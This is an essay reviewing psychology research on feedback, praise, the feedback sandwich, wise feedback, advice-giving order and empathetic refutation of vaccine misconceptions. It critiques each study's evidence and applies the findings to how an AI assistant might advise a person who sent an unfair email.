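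Sivanathan, Molden and colleagues (2008) applied the idea to bad business decisions in *The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalation of commitment*. People who have made a poor investment often put more money into it to show that they were right. Researchers call this escalation of commitment. Ruth would be doing something similar if she defended her first email by sending a second one to the whole company.

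In one experiment, 56 students played a finance chief who had put $10 million into one of two divisions and then learned that it had done badly. Some then filled in a questionnaire about their most important value (the affirmed group), and others about their least important value. Given another $20 million to divide, the affirmed group gave the failing division $8.6 million on average and the other group gave it $12.6 million, a large difference (*d* = 0.94). Students who had not made the original decision gave it $10.2 million. Reflecting on their most important value seems to have relieved students of the need to prove themselves right.

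In a further experiment, the researchers supplied the praise. They asked 84 students to hire a trader, then showed them that the trader had performed poorly. Next, some students received false results from two tests, which put them in the top 10% of their university for creativity. Others were told they were in the top 10% for decision-making, and a third group received no such feedback. All the students then said how suitable the trader was for promotion and how much time they would spend training and working with the trader.

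Praising students' creativity made them less committed to the bad hire than students who received no praise (*d* = 0.56), but praising their decision-making made them more committed (*d* = 0.65). A well-meaning manager would expect the opposite, since reassuring people about their judgement is a common way to soften the news that they have misjudged something.

Sivanathan and colleagues think the praise reminded people of a standard they had just failed to meet, which increased the threat. They didn't measure the threat, though, and there is a simpler explanation. The students had learned that they could turn complex data into "a sound and profitable decision". Someone who believes that has good reason to think the hire was sound too, and the trader was just unlucky.

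The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only about 28 people and the two kinds of praise were less different than their labels suggest. When other students rated how relevant each quality was to the hiring task, decision-making scored 6.27 and creativity 5.54, so they saw creativity as relevant too. The general pattern is more believable because it agrees with Blanton's experiment.

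Telling Ruth "You're obviously a fair-minded colleague" would be risky, because her fairness is what the advice calls into question. She may feel more need to defend the email, or she may take the compliment as evidence that the email was fair, and either way she has less reason to apologise. Praising her sales figures would avoid the question of fairness, but it might remind her that Martin took the credit for them. It's hard to find sincere praise that is unrelated to the situation, especially when all you know about a person is one bad day at work.

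### The feedback sandwich

Managers and teachers often place a criticism between two pieces of praise, a technique called the feedback sandwich. Supporters say it makes criticism easier to accept and less stressful to give and receive. Opponents say it makes the criticism easy to miss, or that people learn to take the opening compliment as a sign that criticism is coming. For a long time, neither side had much evidence.

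*Feedback sandwiches affect perceptions but not performance* (2013) reports two studies of third-year medical students, one with 20 people and the other with 350. The students received written comments from classmates on their patient notes. They believed that feedback sandwiches, which place criticism between two pieces of praise, improved their later work, but there was no evidence that they did.

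Henley and DiGennaro Reed (2015), in *Should You Order the Feedback Sandwich?*, tested the effect of the order of comments. Students did simulated office work, such as folding brochures and filing timesheets, and received one correction and two compliments in different orders. Half received the comments right after each session, and half just before the next session of the same task. The table shows how much faster or slower the students worked than before the feedback began, averaged across both halves.

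| Order of comments | Average change in speed |
|---|---|
| Correction, praise, praise | +0.8% |
| Praise, correction, praise (the sandwich) | −5.3% |
| No feedback | −5.5% |
| Praise, praise, correction | −17.0% |

The experiment had only eight participants, so it doesn't prove that the sandwich fails, though it is sometimes treated as proof. The sandwich was the best arrangement for two of them and the worst for another. The comments were also about the quality of the work, while the researchers measured its speed, and a student who followed the advice to make every timesheet face forwards might well have slowed down. *The influence of feedback statement sequence and goals on task performance* describes a test of the same four arrangements in which people performed better with feedback than without it.

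The sandwich worked better in a larger experiment. In *Sandwich feedback*, Prochazka, Ovcari and Durinik (2020) gave 91 university students 12 mathematics problems. One group then got corrections from a computer, another got the same corrections between two general compliments, and a third got no feedback. The students who got the sandwich spent longer preparing for a second set of problems and solved more of them than either of the other groups.

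The compliments were unrelated to how the students had done, like a stock acknowledgment, yet they seem to have helped. But the experiment compared praise with no praise, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the praise helped because it came first or just because it was positive. Correcting a mathematics test also involves little judgment of a person's character. Encouragement may keep someone working at a problem without making her more willing to accept that she was unfair.

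The clearest test of order comes from the University of Munich. In *Good or Bad News First?*, Kinne (2023) gave business and economics students practice questions before an exam, then told each student their best and worst topics in random order. Apart from the topic names, the wording was the same for everyone.

Students who heard the good news first were more motivated to study. Bad news lowered motivation when it came first, and the good news that followed did not restore it, but bad news that came second did not have this effect. Students in both groups added their weak topic to their study plans, so the opening praise did not hide the criticism. The day after the exam, those who had heard the good news first also felt much better about the feedback.

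They did not study for more hours, and overall their exam results were no better. Kinne did find better results among students whose weak topic came up in the exam, which makes sense if they had been more willing to work on it. That result comes from a subgroup, so it is less reliable than the overall one. Giving the good news first was kinder and had no downside, but it mostly improved how students felt.

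Another study casts doubt on the fear that praise makes people overlook criticism. In *An exploratory field study of students' memory for written feedback comments* (2024), 279 students received comments on a practice exam and tried to recall them a few days later. They remembered only about a quarter of the comments, but they were more likely to remember criticism than praise. However, a student could remember a criticism and still reject it.

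Praise can also make later failure harder to bear. *Positive feedback as a lever to boost students' STEM outcomes* (Park et al., 2024) describes experiments in which children who had been praised for their performance did worse on a new task after failing. Mueller and Dweck (1998) found that, after a failure, children praised for intelligence enjoyed the work less, gave up sooner and performed worse than children praised for effort. A child told she is clever may take failure as proof that she isn't, while one praised for working hard can respond by working harder. Calling Ruth fair-minded carries a similar risk, because it is also a general claim about a person that the next piece of bad news appears to contradict.

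### High standards and confidence in the person

One form of encouragement, which researchers call wise feedback, deals with the criticism directly instead of trying to compensate for it. The critic explains that the criticism reflects high standards and that the person can meet them.

When a White teacher in the United States criticises a Black student's essay, the student may wonder whether the comments reflect the essay or the teacher's prejudice. In *The mentor's dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) asked Black and White undergraduates to write an essay, then sent them detailed, largely negative comments from a White reviewer. Some received only the criticism, some also received general praise, and others received, instead of praise, a statement of high standards and an assurance that the student could meet them.

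When the reviewer gave only criticism, Black students saw more bias in the reviewer than White students did and were less motivated to revise. When the reviewer also invoked high standards and assured students that they could meet them, Black students responded as positively as White students. General praise was less effective than this combination, perhaps because it doesn't explain why the reviewer is being critical. A suspicious student can easily take it as politeness, or as a sign that the reviewer expects little.

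These results concerned people's motivation and their opinions of the reviewer, but *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) measured what students did in real classrooms. In the first experiment, teachers marked essays by 44 seventh-grade students (aged about 12 or 13). The researchers attached one of two notes to each essay, and the teachers didn't know which student got which note. One note said the teacher was giving comments because of high expectations that the student could meet, and the other said only that the comments were feedback.

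Students could then choose whether to revise the essay. Among Black students, 17% of those who got the neutral note revised it, compared with about 70% of those who got the wise note. Among White students, the figures were 62% and 87%. In a second experiment, where everyone had to revise, the wise note improved the final drafts.

These effects are very large for one sentence, and they concern actual revisions, so they are among the strongest results on how to introduce criticism. But half of the 44 students were Black, so each of the two percentages for Black students describes only about 11 people and would have changed considerably if a few of them had decided differently.

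*Wise feedback and trust in higher education* describes an experiment meant to extend the finding, in which 94 undergraduates received either a wise message or a control message from their instructor. The earlier benefits did not appear. The students trusted their instructor and their university at the start, and they continued to do so whichever message they received.

That may explain the result, because a note that removes suspicion can't do much where there is none. In the original experiments, the wise note worked best for Black students who mistrusted their school. Such mistrust is likely to be common in American schools. According to Yeager et al. (2017), 70% of teachers are White in schools where at least half of the students are not, and people are quicker to suspect bias across racial lines. But the original experiments may also have overstated the effect, as small experiments often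 do. Only a large replication among students who distrust their teachers could distinguish between the two explanations.

Wise feedback depends on who gives it. A teacher who has read a student's work for months has some grounds for believing the student can do better, and will be there to read the next draft. An assistant could tell Ruth that it is being direct about her email because she is capable of putting things right with Martin, but it has little basis for that belief after reading one paragraph from her.

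## Is advice better received after emotional support?

An assistant that knows Ruth only from one paragraph could learn more by asking her questions. Bo Feng, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, proposed an integrated model of advice giving in which a helper first offers emotional support, then asks about the problem and helps analyse it, and only then gives advice. Experiments mostly support this order, but the largest relied on imagined conversations with a friend whose advice was easy to accept.

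### What each step is for

*When Should Advice Be Given?* (Feng, 2014) says that emotional support helps people get past the sadness, anxiety or anger caused by a problem, and makes the rest of the conversation feel friendly. This support includes reassurance and encouragement as well as acknowledging and validating feelings.

Calming Ruth down might make her fairer to Martin. *Managing Anger* (2026) describes research in which people who had been made angry were less likely to take another person's point of view. But it also cites an experiment by Van Doorn and colleagues (2014) in which angry people were more willing to confront and correct unfair situations. Ruth still has to talk to Martin about who gets credit for the figures, so she may need some of her anger.

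A helper who doesn't ask questions first may recommend something the person has already tried or can't do, or give advice to someone who only wanted to be heard. Questions also let the person show that they have thought about the problem, which makes the conversation less one-sided. Answering them may change how the person sees the problem. Feng cites a study of counselling by Elliott (1985) as a sign that helping someone analyse a problem can be more useful than giving advice. After hearing the answers, the helper may decide not to give any.

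People often give advice right away, without being asked. In *Relationship closeness predicts unsolicited advice giving in supportive interactions*, Feng and Magen (2016) asked students and members of the public to imagine their own friends complaining to them, for example about hating a tedious job but needing the money. None of the friends asked for advice, but participants gave it in their first reply in about 70% of cases, and they gave more of it to closer friends.

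McAninch, Wehrman and Abendschein (2018), in *Identifying sequences of advice-giving in online military discussion forums*, examined 916 messages and found that only 1% of replies followed the model's order. Someone who posts a question on a forum may wait hours for an answer, so it's unsurprising that most people skip that step. But the model is clearly meant to recommend how to give advice, not to describe how people usually give it.

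### Eleven versions of one conversation

Feng tested the model with 572 American and 540 Chinese students. Each read a transcript of a conversation between themselves and a friend, about either failing an important exam or being underpaid in a part-time job. The friend's advice on each problem was the same in every version, but Feng varied whether the friend also offered emotional support, asked questions, did both or did neither, and the order in which the friend did these things.

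This gives eleven versions: six arrangements of all three moves, four that pair advice with one other move, and one with advice alone. Students rated the advice's quality and how likely they would be to follow it, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Move and rating | Before the advice | After the advice | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: quality of advice | 5.74 | 5.49 | 5.15 |
| Emotional support: intention to follow it | 5.31 | 4.93 | 4.81 |
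| Questions: quality of advice | 5.76 | 5.15 | 5.21 |
| Questions: intention to follow it | 5.28 | 4.96 | 4.82 |

Students responded best when the friend offered support before giving advice. The difference from no support was roughly medium, at *d* = 0.57 for quality and 0.42 for intention. But that comparison alone doesn't show whether the order mattered, because offering support after the advice might have worked just as well.

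The versions with support after the advice help separate the effect of support from the effect of its timing. Advice followed by support scored 0.34 points higher on quality than advice with no support, and moving the support before the advice added another 0.25. For intention to follow the advice, the corresponding figures were 0.12 and 0.38. Late support seems to have improved students' opinion of the advice without making them much more willing to follow it.

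The separation isn't perfect, because half of the versions with early support also had questions before the advice, compared with a quarter of those with late support. If the effects of support and questions simply add up, and the groups were about the same size, a rough correction reduces the benefit of earlier support from 0.25 to about 0.1 for quality, but only from 0.38 to about 0.3 for intention. So the order of support and advice probably affected what students intended to do, but the evidence that it affected their rating of the advice is weaker.

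Questions improved the perceived quality of the advice only when they came before it. The advice never changed in this experiment, so early questions can't have made it better, as they could in an ordinary conversation. They may have made the friend seem more careful.

The questions may also have brought out facts that made the advice look better. In Feng's sample conversation about pay, the friend asks what people with similar qualifications earn, and the student answers that they have looked into it and are definitely underpaid. That answer provides some evidence for the friend's suggestion to ask for a raise. In a real conversation, the answers could also change the advice, a benefit the experiment leaves out. Feng's earlier test of the model, published in 2009, found no benefit from asking questions.

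### Should support come before the questions?

Two of the versions contained all three moves and ended with the advice, and differed only in whether support or questions came first. When support came first, students rated the advice about half a point higher, and their willingness to follow it was higher by a similar amount (*d* is about 0.5 for both).

This is the experiment's clearest evidence that order matters, and it comes from 220 people. A likely reason is that the student in the transcript has just told the friend how frustrating the situation is. A friend who responds by asking about salary standards seems not to have heard, and sympathy offered two questions later may sound like an afterthought.

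Feng nevertheless describes the overall advantage of the recommended order as relatively small. Feng suggests this is because the advice was already good and politely worded, the student had said that they didn't know what to do, and neither problem was very serious. Support might matter more for someone who hasn't asked for advice or who has lost a job. Ruth, like Feng's students, has asked for advice.

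### American and Chinese students

Feng expected American students to care more than Chinese students about both support and questions, on the theory that people in more individualistic cultures place more value on having their feelings recognised and on being allowed to show their competence. Americans did rate the advice 0.40 points higher than Chinese students, both when the friend offered support (5.81 against 5.41) and when the friend asked questions (5.77 against 5.37). The two groups did not differ significantly in their intention to follow the advice.

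Feng counts these gaps as partial support for the prediction, but Americans rated the advice higher overall, averaging 5.72 against 5.25 across all versions. The gap was no wider when the friend was supportive, and the effect of support on ratings did not differ significantly between the two countries, so the results don't show that Americans valued support more. They may just have been more willing to give high scores. Feng mentions research suggesting that Asian respondents tend to choose the middle of a scale.

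The kind of problem made a clearer difference. Americans were more willing to follow the advice about pay than the advice about the exam (5.39 versus 4.90), while Chinese students were more willing to follow the exam advice (5.21 versus 4.94). Among Americans, this gap was about as large as the average difference between early support and no support. Feng's dissertation, *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, reports an earlier experiment with 431 American and 220 Chinese students. Those students also preferred advice that followed the three-step order, and the two groups again responded similarly.

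### Support that takes the person's side

The experiment on face mentioned earlier followed up on this research. It tested whether the friend's moves helped by showing regard for face or by making the conversation seem more normal. Regard for positive face, the wish for approval, helped explain the benefit of emotional support. Neither explanation accounted for the benefit of the questions, which remains unclear.

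If this is right, early support helps because people feel approved of, whereas under reactance theory it would have to make them feel less pressured. However, someone who liked the advice for other reasons might also have judged the friend to be more respectful.

What the friend approves of also matters. In Feng's sample conversation, the friend says that the student's frustration is understandable, adds that "you deserve to be paid enough for it", and then recommends asking for a raise. This goes beyond validation, because the friend endorses the student's complaint before giving advice that follows directly from it.

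The equivalent for Ruth would be "You deserve the credit for those figures." That leads naturally to advice to demand the credit, but not to advice to apologise. The conversation about pay therefore shows that people like support followed by advice that takes their side, but it can't show whether support would help someone accept that they had treated a colleague badly.

If approval is what helps, more of it might help more. Malloch, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Advice Padded With Encouragement*, tested this by adding a fourth move, esteem support, or encouragement that builds a person's confidence. For Ruth, it might be "You've handled harder conversations than this." They compared the original three steps with versions that added encouragement either just before the advice or after it.

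In the first experiment, with 371 people recruited online, ending on encouragement did not significantly improve ratings of the advice. In the second, with 364 students, it improved neither the ratings nor the intention to follow the advice. With perhaps 120 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a small benefit, but they give no reason to think that advice needs encouragement at the end if it already begins with emotional support.

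### What happens in real conversations?

Nobody is upset in an imagined conversation. The students who read about an underpaid job could consider the friend's advice calmly, and following it carried no risk for them. They may also have answered as they thought a reasonable person should. Feng acknowledges that people might react differently in a real conversation, where they also have an image to keep up. A transcript can show how people judge supportive words, but not whether those words would calm them down or whether they would ask for the raise.

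Real conversations are harder to control. In *Testing Advice Response Theory in Interactions With Friends*, MacGeorge, Guntzviller and colleagues (2016) asked pairs of friends to list unresolved problems that didn't involve each other, chose the most serious one the pair hadn't already discussed, and had them talk about it for up to 15 minutes. The researchers didn't tell the other friend to give advice, but in about two-thirds of the 359 pairs, the person with the problem reported receiving some.

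MacGeorge, Guntzviller and colleagues (2017) used similar conversations in a later study with 228 people, *The Influence of Emotional Support Quality on Advice Evaluation and Outcomes*. They scored the transcripts for how well the friend recognised and responded to the person's feelings. People who received better support tended to respond better to the advice, and their opinions of its politeness and content accounted for this link. Comfort may therefore improve people's opinion of what the adviser recommends, as well as of the adviser's manners.

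Unlike Feng, these researchers couldn't hold the advice constant, and a friend who listens closely enough to comfort someone well may also give better advice. They also measured the quality of the support, but not whether it came before the advice, so their results can't confirm that support should come first.

These real conversations may not have involved much disagreement either. In the 2016 study, people gave an average of 3.76 out of 5 when asked whether they had already planned to do what their friend suggested. Much of the advice must therefore have been welcome before the friend offered any emotional support.

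Some evidence also suggests that people want help with the problem more than comfort. In *Advisor Interaction Goals and Verbal Messages*, both advisers and the people they advised rated the adviser's behaviour as more helpful when the adviser was keener to solve the problem. A stronger wish to give emotional support was not linked to helpfulness in the same way. This doesn't contradict the other studies, because wanting to comfort someone isn't the same as doing it well, but the finding suggests that comfort is a poor substitute for help in solving the problem.

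*Advice Response Theory* (Vu, Li and High, 2025) combined the available studies of how people respond to advice. The content of the advice affected people's intention to follow it more than their rating of its quality or how well it helped them cope. The reverse was true of politeness and the adviser's personal qualities. This suggests that a kind opening would improve Ruth's opinion of the reply more than it would raise the chance that she apologises.

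Feng's results fit this only partly. Early support had a somewhat larger overall effect on ratings than on intention, but intention changed more than ratings did when the support came before the advice instead of after it. If comfort improves people's opinion of the content, as the study of 228 people suggests, it could still affect what they intend to do.

### Feeling better and recovering

Emotional support also has its own purpose, to help someone who is upset. People commonly believe that talking about a bad experience to a sympathetic listener gets rid of the distress. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tested this with 89 people who watched a distressing film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps, then discussed it with someone close to them, usually a friend.

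The researchers had secretly told some listeners to be sympathetic and others to stay emotionally neutral. Half of each group also reframed the film, for example by saying that such pictures had led to stricter laws and that people are capable of great kindness too. Two days later, the participants watched the film again.

| Listener's response | Upset after the talk (1 to 10) | Upset two days later (1 to 10) | Closeness after the talk (1 to 7) | Benefit reported two days later (1 to 7) |
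|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy and reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 4.62 |
| Sympathy only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 4.47 |
| Reframing only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 4.23 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 3.70 |

Reframing made people about 0.9 points less upset right after the conversation and about 1.4 points less upset two days later. Sympathy made them feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but about 0.8 points more upset at first. None of these effects of sympathy was detectable two days later.

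People who had received sympathy still tended to say that the conversation had done them more good, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. This is odd because participants were asked whether the conversation had reduced their negative feelings and given them a new perspective, and sympathy had done neither. Nils and Rimé suggest that people mistake the comfort of being listened to for recovery.

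The extra distress has other possible explanations. A sympathetic friend may make it easier to admit to being upset, and a friend who suddenly turns cold may be distracting. But an earlier experiment by Lepore and colleagues (2004) found something similar. People who discussed a disturbing film with someone who challenged their view of it later coped better with seeing it again than people who hadn't talked about it, but people who talked to someone who validated their reactions did not.

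The listeners who reframed the film, even the supposedly neutral ones, had instructions to tell participants that their emotions were "completely normal and legitimate" before explaining how to overcome them. The experiment therefore compared reframing that included a validating remark with no reframing at all. It can't show that reframing works without such a remark, or that sympathy is useless and advisers should go straight to the other side of the story.

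Adding sympathy did not significantly weaken the benefit of reframing either, and people who got both felt closer to their listener. Nils and Rimé suggest that comfort may be better just after an upsetting event, when people aren't ready to see it differently, and reframing may be better later, but they did not test this.

For Ruth, reframing might mean suggesting that Martin was nervous in front of the director and forgot to mention her. That might relieve some of her anger for longer than sympathy would. But the people in the experiment had only watched a film, and nobody told them they had done something wrong. Ruth also has to accept that her email was unfair to Martin, whatever his reasons were.

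### The question that a two-part reply leaves out

An acknowledge-then-advise reply includes the first and last steps of Feng's model but skips the middle one. This is understandable in a written comment on an essay, where the teacher can't wait for an answer. A chatbot can ask Ruth a question and wait for her reply, but AI assistants rarely do.

The missing step matters more when the adviser has heard only one side. If Ruth says she left the meeting early, she may have missed the slide with her name on it, and would then owe Martin an apology for a false accusation as well as for insulting him in front of the team. If he has taken credit for her work twice before, she still owes him an apology for copying everyone in, but a fifteen-minute talk with him may not solve the problem. The assistant can't work out which advice she needs by describing her feelings more accurately.

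Feng's order is a problem here because the helper has to offer support before learning the facts. In the conversation about pay, the friend says the student deserves more money before asking whether the pay is low. The student turns out to be underpaid, but the friend didn't know that yet. If an assistant begins by telling Ruth how badly Martin treated her, it will be awkward to suggest, after hearing her answer, that he may not have.

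It could avoid this by acknowledging only what will be true whatever she answers: "Walking into the office today is going to be hard. Before you write to Martin, did you see all of his slides?" This follows the model's order without taking a side. But it delays the advice, which may irritate someone who has asked a direct question, especially if the assistant asks several questions or could have answered without them. Feng's students read complete conversations and never had to wait for the advice, so the experiment doesn't show how much questioning people will tolerate.

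Feng warns against treating the model as a formula and advises helpers to watch how the other person reacts and depart from the order when necessary. If Ruth replies that she has seen the slides and just wants help with the wording, the assistant should help her write the apology.

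## Does an empathetic correction change more minds than a plain one?

Suppose Ruth tells the assistant that she left the meeting early, and the slides she pastes in show her name on the last one. The assistant now has to correct her belief that Martin didn't credit her. It could explain straight away that he did, which would be a direct refutation. Or it could first say that anyone would be angry to see two weeks of their work presented without their name, and then explain that hers was there, which would be an empathetic refutation. Researchers have compared the two mainly in conversations about vaccines. In the closest comparison, people approved more of the empathetic version, but there was little sign that it changed more minds.

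### The Empathetic Refutational Interview

Holford, Schmid and colleagues set out a method for doctors and nurses whose patients are reluctant to have a vaccine in *The Empathetic Refutational Interview to Tackle Vaccine Misconceptions* (2024). The clinician first asks open questions to elicit the patient's concerns and listens for the fear, value or worldview behind them. The clinician then affirms whatever is reasonable in those concerns before refuting the mistaken claim, explaining why it is wrong and what is true instead. Finally, the clinician gives the patient information about vaccination, such as the risks of the disease or how vaccinated people protect others.

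The method distinguishes a claim from the attitude behind it. Someone who calls vaccination a secret plot may distrust official accounts of most things, while someone who calls it a tool of government control may mainly care about liberty. A doctor can respect either attitude and still correct the claim.

Holford (2022), in *Report on Experiments to develop empathetic refutational interview*, explains the order of the steps partly by reactance. A patient who already feels that the doctor cares should find the correction less threatening, and so have less reason to resist it. But Holford advises doctors to begin by treating vaccination as the default ("Let's administer your vaccinations today"), because research has found this more effective than asking whether the patient wants to discuss it. The interview is for patients who then object.

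### Affirming the concern but not the claim

In an example from the supplement to the 2024 article, a patient called Tom says that medical authorities are overreacting and now recommend vaccines for every minor illness. His doctor, Dr Jones, can see why Tom wouldn't automatically trust that vaccines are necessary, and adds that doctors don't want to overuse any medicine and that diseases sometimes seem mild. Dr Jones then corrects Tom, explaining that nobody can know in advance how badly a disease will affect them, and that the recommended vaccines protect against diseases that can be severe.

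Dr Jones's first remark validates Tom's doubt. The other two name an aim that doctor and patient share and a fact that Tom has right. The doctor agrees with something true that is close to the false claim, but never accepts that the authorities are overreacting.

Some claims make this harder. When Tom says elsewhere that the authorities are lying about vaccines, Dr Jones first grants that people aren't always told the whole truth, then explains that independent experts also check vaccine safety. A suspicious reader could easily remember only the concession.

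With Ruth, the assistant can avoid the problem by affirming something that doesn't depend on what Martin did. It can say "Anyone would be angry to see their work presented without their name," which is true even though her name was on the slides. If it said "Martin should have credited you," the correction would contradict the opening.

### Large gains over a very weak reply

In 2022, Holford and colleagues tested the four steps in four experiments with 2,545 people, most of whom opposed vaccination or were undecided. The first experiment, with 226 British people who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine, tested only the eliciting step. Some participants explained in detail how they had arrived at their arguments against vaccines, and others just listed their reasons. The researchers hoped that people who tried to explain would notice gaps in their knowledge.

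Both groups came to support the arguments slightly less, but only those who explained became less confident that they could justify them. The later experiments did not repeat this result. In the last one, support for the arguments fell further among people who had read a page about dental hygiene than among those who had explained themselves. Holford still recommends asking patients for their reasons, since asking did no apparent harm and a doctor can't affirm a concern without knowing what it is. Participants also typed their explanations into a survey, which is quite different from having a doctor listen to them.

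The second experiment tested the affirmation and the refutation together. 1,100 British people read an online forum discussion in which one of Tom's arguments was followed by one of two replies from Dr Jones. Readers found the empathetic refutation much more compelling than the other reply (5.18 against 3.72 out of 7, *d* = 0.92) and supported it more (4.93 against 4.23).

In the other reply, Dr Jones said only "I know that the recommended vaccines are safe and effective." The empathetic reply was kinder, but it also gave reasons, which this one didn't. Almost any argument should seem more compelling than no argument, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from empathy.

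The third experiment, with 519 unvaccinated British people, had the same problem. Participants saw Dr Jones answer the two arguments they supported most. They again found the empathetic refutation far more compelling than the one-line reply (4.13 against 2.26), and it left them more trusting of the doctor and more open to hearing further information. Holford acknowledges in the project report that these results might come from the factual refutation rather than the empathy.

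The empathetic reply changed few opinions, even when it included reasons. In the second experiment, readers' support for Tom's argument averaged 3.45 after the empathetic refutation and 3.42 after the one-line reply. The two replies also did not differ in how they changed readers' attitudes to vaccines. In the third experiment, the rise in vaccine acceptance did not differ significantly between the group that received the whole method and the comparison group on any of the four measures. When the researchers averaged the four measures, an analysis they had not planned in advance, acceptance rose by 0.24 points with the whole method and 0.16 points in the comparison group, a difference that just reached statistical significance (*p* = .046).

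### The same rebuttal with and without affirmation

The fourth experiment added the missing comparison between a direct and an empathetic refutation. The researchers recruited 700 Americans who did not have a positive view of COVID-19 vaccines, and again showed each of them Tom making the two arguments that person supported most. Of these participants, 370 read Dr Jones's one-line reply, 164 read a direct refutation, and 166 read an empathetic refutation with the same factual rebuttal.

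The table shows their average ratings of Dr Jones. The last column compares only the two refutations. It gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if affirmation had no effect. By convention, a value below .05 counts as statistically significant.

| Rating | One-line reply | Direct refutation | Empathetic refutation | Direct against empathetic (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
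| Support for the reply (1 to 7) | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.83 | .013 |
| How compelling it was (1 to 7) | 2.72 | 3.68 | 4.13 | .144 |
| Openness to hearing more (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 3.81 | 4.16 | .627 |
| Trust in Dr Jones (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.84 | 3.03 | .570 |

Affirmation made people support the doctor's reply more, a small-to-medium effect (*d* ≈ 0.36), but did not significantly affect the other three ratings. It also did not significantly affect how much people's willingness to be vaccinated changed (*p* = .417) or how much their support for the mistaken arguments fell (*p* = .733).

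Adding reasons to the one-line reply raised its average compellingness by 0.96 points, and adding affirmation raised it by another 0.45. Affirmation had the larger effect on average support, adding 0.64 points compared with 0.14 for reasons. So the argument may have made the reply convincing, while the affirmation may have made people approve of it.

That would fit the wording of the question, which asked how much people supported "Dr Jones' response to Tom". Someone who thinks Tom is right about vaccines could still approve of a doctor who treats him politely. The question therefore measured how people rated the message, not whether they changed their beliefs.

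The averages also slightly overstate the effect of affirmation, probably because the people who read the empathetic version happened to view doctors somewhat more favourably from the start. When the researchers adjusted for how much people had supported the arguments and trusted doctors beforehand, all four differences became weaker. Without that adjustment, the gap in compellingness would also have been significant.

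The two refutations differed in tone as well as affirmation. The direct one opened with "That's not true", and the researchers deliberately made its language colder and more impersonal. The empathetic doctor told Tom that nobody could know "how you'll be affected by a disease", while the direct doctor spoke of how "one" would be affected. Readers may have been reacting to the direct doctor's brusqueness as much as to the empathetic doctor's understanding. A civil reply with no affirmation would have been a fairer comparison, and the gap might have been smaller.

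Finally, one significant result out of six is not very strong evidence. If affirmation had no effect on any of the six outcomes, the chance of at least one result as strong as *p* = .013 could be as high as 8%. The difference in support is probably real, since we would expect people to prefer a courteous doctor, but the study needs to be replicated.

### Could the experiment have missed a benefit?

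Affirmation may have an effect even when a result isn't significant. The empathetic version scored higher on all four ratings of the doctor, and Holford cites this consistency in its favour. However, the same people gave all four ratings, so someone who liked Dr Jones would probably have scored the doctor higher on everything.

The researchers chose the sample size to detect differences in how attitudes changed across four groups, not a difference between the two refutations. With about 165 people in each group, a simple comparison has roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.3, but only about a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.2. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions improves these odds somewhat, but the experiment could still easily have missed a small effect on trust or compellingness.

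The evidence is clearer on willingness to be vaccinated, because people's scores changed so little. On a combined seven-point measure, willingness rose by 0.13 points after the empathetic refutation and by 0.09 after the direct one. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between about −0.05 and 0.13 points. Affirmation might help a little on this measure, but a large immediate benefit is unlikely.

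The refutations themselves may have had little effect for affirmation to improve. Everyone who read a refutation also read an illustrated page of vaccine facts, as did half of those who read the one-line reply. Among people who read the one-line reply and the facts, willingness rose by 0.15 points, at least as much as in either refutation group. Among those who read the reply without the facts, it changed by only 0.02. The page of facts may therefore account for most of the change. Holford points out that people in an experiment are more likely to read such a page than patients who take a leaflet home.

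A more serious limitation is that participants in these experiments only read about a doctor correcting Tom. They often shared his opinion, but they hadn't said so to anyone in person. If affirmation works by making a correction less humiliating, its benefit might appear only when people are corrected themselves. Holford expects the method to work better in person, because motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out people's own reasons to change, has increased vaccination in other research. That expectation is reasonable, but these experiments can't confirm it. They also didn't measure reactance, so they can't show whether affirmation made the correction feel less threatening.

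Holford's overall judgement is more favourable than these results. The project report concludes that the evidence "strongly supports that people respond better" to a correction with affirmation and empathy, though it allows that the effect may be smaller for some people. The 2024 article also emphasises large effects compared with controls. This is accurate for the one-line reply, but a reader could easily conclude that empathy produced those effects.

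### Conversations with real patients

The first test in real consultations took place in Romania, where vaccination rates are among the lowest in Europe. Fasce, Mustață and colleagues (2025), in *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*, recruited 30 family doctors. Ten received six hours of training in the Empathetic Refutational Interview, ten received six hours in motivational interviewing, and ten received none. The doctors then talked to 334 patients hesitant about vaccines against influenza or human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer.

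Patients' willingness to have the vaccine rose by an average of 1.79 points when their doctor had trained in the empathetic method, compared with 0.43 points when the doctor had no training. But the doctors chose their own groups according to when they were free, and patients in the empathetic group started out less willing, at 4.20 compared with 5.39 in the untrained group. People who start unusually low tend to score higher the next time whatever happens in between, and they also have more room to rise.

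After adjusting for this and for the possibility that patients of the same doctor respond alike, the researchers still found greater willingness in the empathetic group (6.24 against 5.46, *p* = .023). Attitudes to vaccines, satisfaction with the doctor and remaining doubts did not differ significantly. More patients in the empathetic group booked a vaccination appointment, but this difference was not significant either (*p* = .064).

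These results are encouraging for the method as a whole, and they come from people who had a real decision to make. They don't show that empathy made the correction work, because no group of doctors was trained in direct refutation. The trained doctors may also have known more about common myths or felt more confident. Fasce and colleagues recommend comparing the method with a factual, non-empathetic refutation in a future trial.

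The patients whose doctors had learned motivational interviewing did about as well. Compared with patients of untrained doctors, they were significantly more likely to book an appointment (*p* = .031), but their willingness did not rise significantly more (*p* = .070). Doctors using this approach offer information with the patient's permission but do not set out to refute misconceptions. With ten doctors in each group, the trial can't establish which training works better, but it gives no clear sign that adding refutation improves on motivational interviewing.

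Time may have mattered too. The untrained doctors also talked with their patients for longer than usual, and half of those patients booked an appointment, which the researchers call remarkably high for people who had been hesitant. One untrained doctor said they had never had time for such conversations since taking over the practice. A chatbot doesn't keep other patients waiting, so it could offer this extra time without any special opening.

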